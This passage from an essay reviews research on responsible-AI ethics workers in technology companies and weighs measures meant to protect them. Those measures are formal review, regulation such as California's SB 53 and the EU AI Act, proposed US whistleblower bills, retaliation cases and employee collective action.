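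This suggests Kate may concede too much when she avoids the subject of ethics, since sceptical engineers did engage with a harm once it was vivid and concerned their own system. But spending longer on a form is a much smaller step than changing a product, and only nine participants answered a follow-up survey two months later. The participants also heard about the harms from researchers and software, and engineers might be much less receptive to an ethics worker who told the same story two weeks before a launch.

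The 2026 review lists long-term profit and reputation among the main reasons practitioners give leaders for supporting responsible AI, along with legal compliance, customer demand and making the work easier. Deng and colleagues warn that relying too much on profit risks turning the work into a branding exercise, and they cite research on companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit the business. Workers who argue from profit also have to show that their work is profitable, which James never saw his team do.

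Customer demand can be more persuasive because the money is more immediate. In two of the studies reviewed, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. But the people a product harms are often not its customers. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model can't threaten to stop paying for it.

The product-quality argument is weakest when the right answer is not to use AI at all. Several of Ali's interviewees had seen a case where the solution was to build the feature without AI rather than correct the model. A worker who has introduced herself as someone who helps teams make better AI products will find it hard to recommend leaving AI out. One consultant doubted that many products met a real need and remarked that "nobody needs better ads".

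Quiet tactics may also keep ethics workers unknown to the teams that most need them. Only one of the six product managers who replied to Ali and colleagues had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. That is unsurprising if ethics workers avoid the word "ethics" and spend their time with teams that already welcome them, though some of the companies may not have had a responsible AI team.

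## Measures meant to return the risk to the company

A worker can fix a particular problem through persuasion, but has to take the same risk again with the next one. Ali and colleagues discuss four measures that could change this: formal review inside the company, government regulation, legal protection for whistleblowers, and collective action by employees. The interviews are good evidence of why workers want these measures, but much weaker evidence that the measures work, because most interviewees were describing measures their companies lacked.

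### Formal review

Formalization turns ethics work from a favour into a required step with named reviewers. A small minority of interviewees described the process illustrated earlier, in which an impact assessment sends any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. Stanford HAI gives bail and sentencing as examples of sensitive uses. The ethics and product teams then work out whether the product could treat some demographic groups unfairly. If so, the ethics team stays involved until the end.

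This would change the two conditions that caused Ali's interviewees the most trouble, late consultation and lack of authority. Ali argues for more bureaucracy for this reason. She told Stanford HAI that product teams can easily ignore a worker who approaches them as an equal, but that with rules, ethics workers "don't have to convince people of the value of their work". She doesn't expect companies to stop prioritizing frequent launches.

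Some interviewees also suggested that the company give "ethics champion" bonuses to teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. A bonus might make a product manager less resentful of a delay, but somebody would have to decide what counts as "less biased", which is the measurement problem again. It would also not help a worker whose warning the team rejected.

Ali's main worry about formal review is that it could become box-ticking, where a product team lists the steps it is willing to take and skips the questions that need thought. Her interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for the same reason, but they thought a checklist could at least alert an expert, who could then talk to the team properly.

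A review also needs the power to change something. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. Many interviewees admired the compulsory checks in security and privacy, but even those fields rely on individual employees to champion these concerns within software teams.

### What has changed since the interviews

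The August 2026 review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues is the best check on whether the findings from the 2022 interviews still hold. They searched research databases for peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, then followed citations until they found nothing new. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, so the review mostly collects what practitioners told researchers, as Ali's study did. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind.

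In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Some organizations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" but did not ask them to look for bias. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe in-house testing procedures, compulsory checklists, internal audits and steering committees. One research project interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence of change than comparing different people in different years.

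However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This count covers the whole period, so it does not show that priorities have stayed the same since 2023, but Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that report the same problem. They also found that design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI, where they exist, often lack job security.

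My reading of this would be that the interviews are out of date on one point and still fairly accurate on the rest.

Formal review was unusual among Ali's interviewees and is probably more common now, but their account of deadlines, budgets and priorities still matches recent research. It is less clear whether raising a concern has become safer, since knowing that a company has a committee is little help in judging what happens to someone who objects. Deng and colleagues also call for research on laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace of work may create different problems.

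### Regulation

Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it came with financial penalties. Morgan had said that no vice-president gained anything by standing up for an ethics team. A large enough fine could give vice-presidents a reason to do so.

Legal standards would also help with the burden of proof. Khan, who had worked for years at a large technology company, thought the field still had to define "what it means for something to be socially beneficial". Interviewees wondered, for example, whether a company should launch a model that is useful overall but less accurate for some groups. Individual employees often have to settle such questions.

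The same interviewees feared one-size-fits-all rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic information about its users. Ali and colleagues add in their policy brief that numerical thresholds for fairness could backfire, because no single measure suits every product.

This warning is in tension with the engineers' requests for a pass mark. In the earlier illustration, the hiring model shortlists qualified women at 75 percent of the rate for qualified men (45 divided by 60). A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of possible discrimination. The junior employee could use the 80 percent figure when the product manager asks how big a gap is acceptable. But a model with a ratio of 81 percent would pass while still disadvantaging women. A crude threshold may therefore protect the worker better than it protects the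 public.

Reasonable evidence suggests that law gets companies' attention. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often credited EU regulation for this. In the four surveys that compared concerns, practitioners ranked privacy first, which the reviewers connect to existing privacy law. Even the prospect of regulation led some companies to create roles and set money aside.

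The evidence that law changes products is less encouraging. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with legal scholar Lauren Edelman's finding that employers responded to vague duties under anti-discrimination law by setting up procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. This is the means–ends gap that Bromley and Powell described. To avoid it, the reviewers want regulators to ask companies what they did about the risks they found, and to rely less on exhaustive reporting.

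The policy brief makes two further recommendations. Governments could require companies to include ethics work early in a project, which would address Gabriel's complaint about late consultation. Widely accepted standards could also help workers argue against using AI at all. Neither would stop a reorganization from breaking up working relationships, or help much with a harm that the rules don't cover.

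### Whistleblower protection

Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Dave felt he lacked, would address the last step, when the person who speaks up is punished. It would not give that person the authority to delay a launch. Ali and colleagues want both companies and governments to adopt stronger protections, and since 2023 American lawmakers have passed one state law and proposed several federal ones. Each can be judged by whether it would protect the junior employee with the biased hiring model.

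California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law protects certain safety staff who report a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a foreseeable one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is big enough to qualify.

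SB 53 usefully lets all employees report violations of the law itself and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. The statute, reproduced on FindLaw, also bars contracts that stop these staff from making protected reports. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

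California's older, general whistleblower law would help her more. It protects employees in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. The 75 percent ratio might give her reasonable cause, though the company could reply that it had not yet launched the model and so had broken no law. The general law does not cover contractors, and it would not have covered James if he had found that his company's platform caused serious but legal harm.

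The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, fits her case better. It would cover any violation of federal law connected with developing or using AI, and an employee would need only a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It would protect contractors, as well as people who tell a supervisor or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, which is how ethics workers usually raise concerns. A worker who won a case would get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

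The bill also covers a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. Hiring bias probably isn't such a danger, so she would have to rely on discrimination law. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and a company might try to stretch that exception to cover its own product.

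The bill has made little progress on its own. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this the original bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

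The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate's had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. Even if a defence bill becomes law, it will help AI workers only if the final text includes the amendment.

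A third proposal, the FTC Whistleblower Act, reached the House on 9 October 2026. It would protect and offer incentives to current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the press release *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that workers who go to the FTC today "take the risk alone", which is very close to Ali's argument. The bill might cover the hiring model if the company advertised it as fair while knowing about the gap. But hiring discrimination is mainly another agency's responsibility, and ethics workers usually speak to colleagues long before they would consider contacting a regulator. Federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

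In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the Act. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to check their data for bias. Where those requirements are in force, a European employee could have a fairly strong case. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members, even though both partners in San Francisco Bay Area couples often work in AI.

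### Proving retaliation

A worker whose report qualifies for protection may still struggle to show that the company punished them for it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, recount the case from a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

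The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an unrelated complaint that arrived in the same weeks. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and the company holds most of the records that might settle it. Colleagues can't tell either, so the case may discourage them from speaking up, whatever the real reason was.

Both SB 53 and the federal bill are meant to make such cases easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. But concerns about child safety would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the executive might not have been able to use that rule. Retaliation is even harder to prove when someone misses a promotion, because a manager can nearly always find another reason.

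Well-known cases like the OpenAI dismissal also can't be used to estimate how often companies retaliate, because a dismissal is often what makes a case famous. An ordinary ethics worker can't judge from them how risky it is to raise a concern with a product team.

### Collective action

Ali and colleagues prefer collective action and structural reform to reliance on individuals, and they were encouraged by the growth of organizing among technology workers. Collective action would mainly reduce the risk to each worker who objects. Sam was taking a risk by being "very loud" alone. A company would find it harder to single her out if dozens of colleagues, including senior engineers, had made the same objection. This could help workers like Ayesha most, because they would no longer have to be the only person in the room to object.

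In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signers complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity.

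OpenAI backed down over the equity after one man's refusal drew press coverage, so the concession is poor evidence that collective action works. The letter's effect is harder to trace. The federal bill introduced the following year covers dangers that are not illegal, as the signatories wanted, but it has not become law, and its sponsors may have had other reasons for including them.

Protest after the fact has a weaker record. Many Google employees publicly condemned Gebru's firing in 2020, but she did not get her job back. A permanent body might do better, because employees would not have to organize from scratch each time. Deng and colleagues cite a study of German practitioners which found that the country's tradition of works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's staff, had helped establish ethical frameworks at work. Few American technology workers have a similar body,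 and an ethics worker whose colleagues change with every reorganization would find it hard to set one up.
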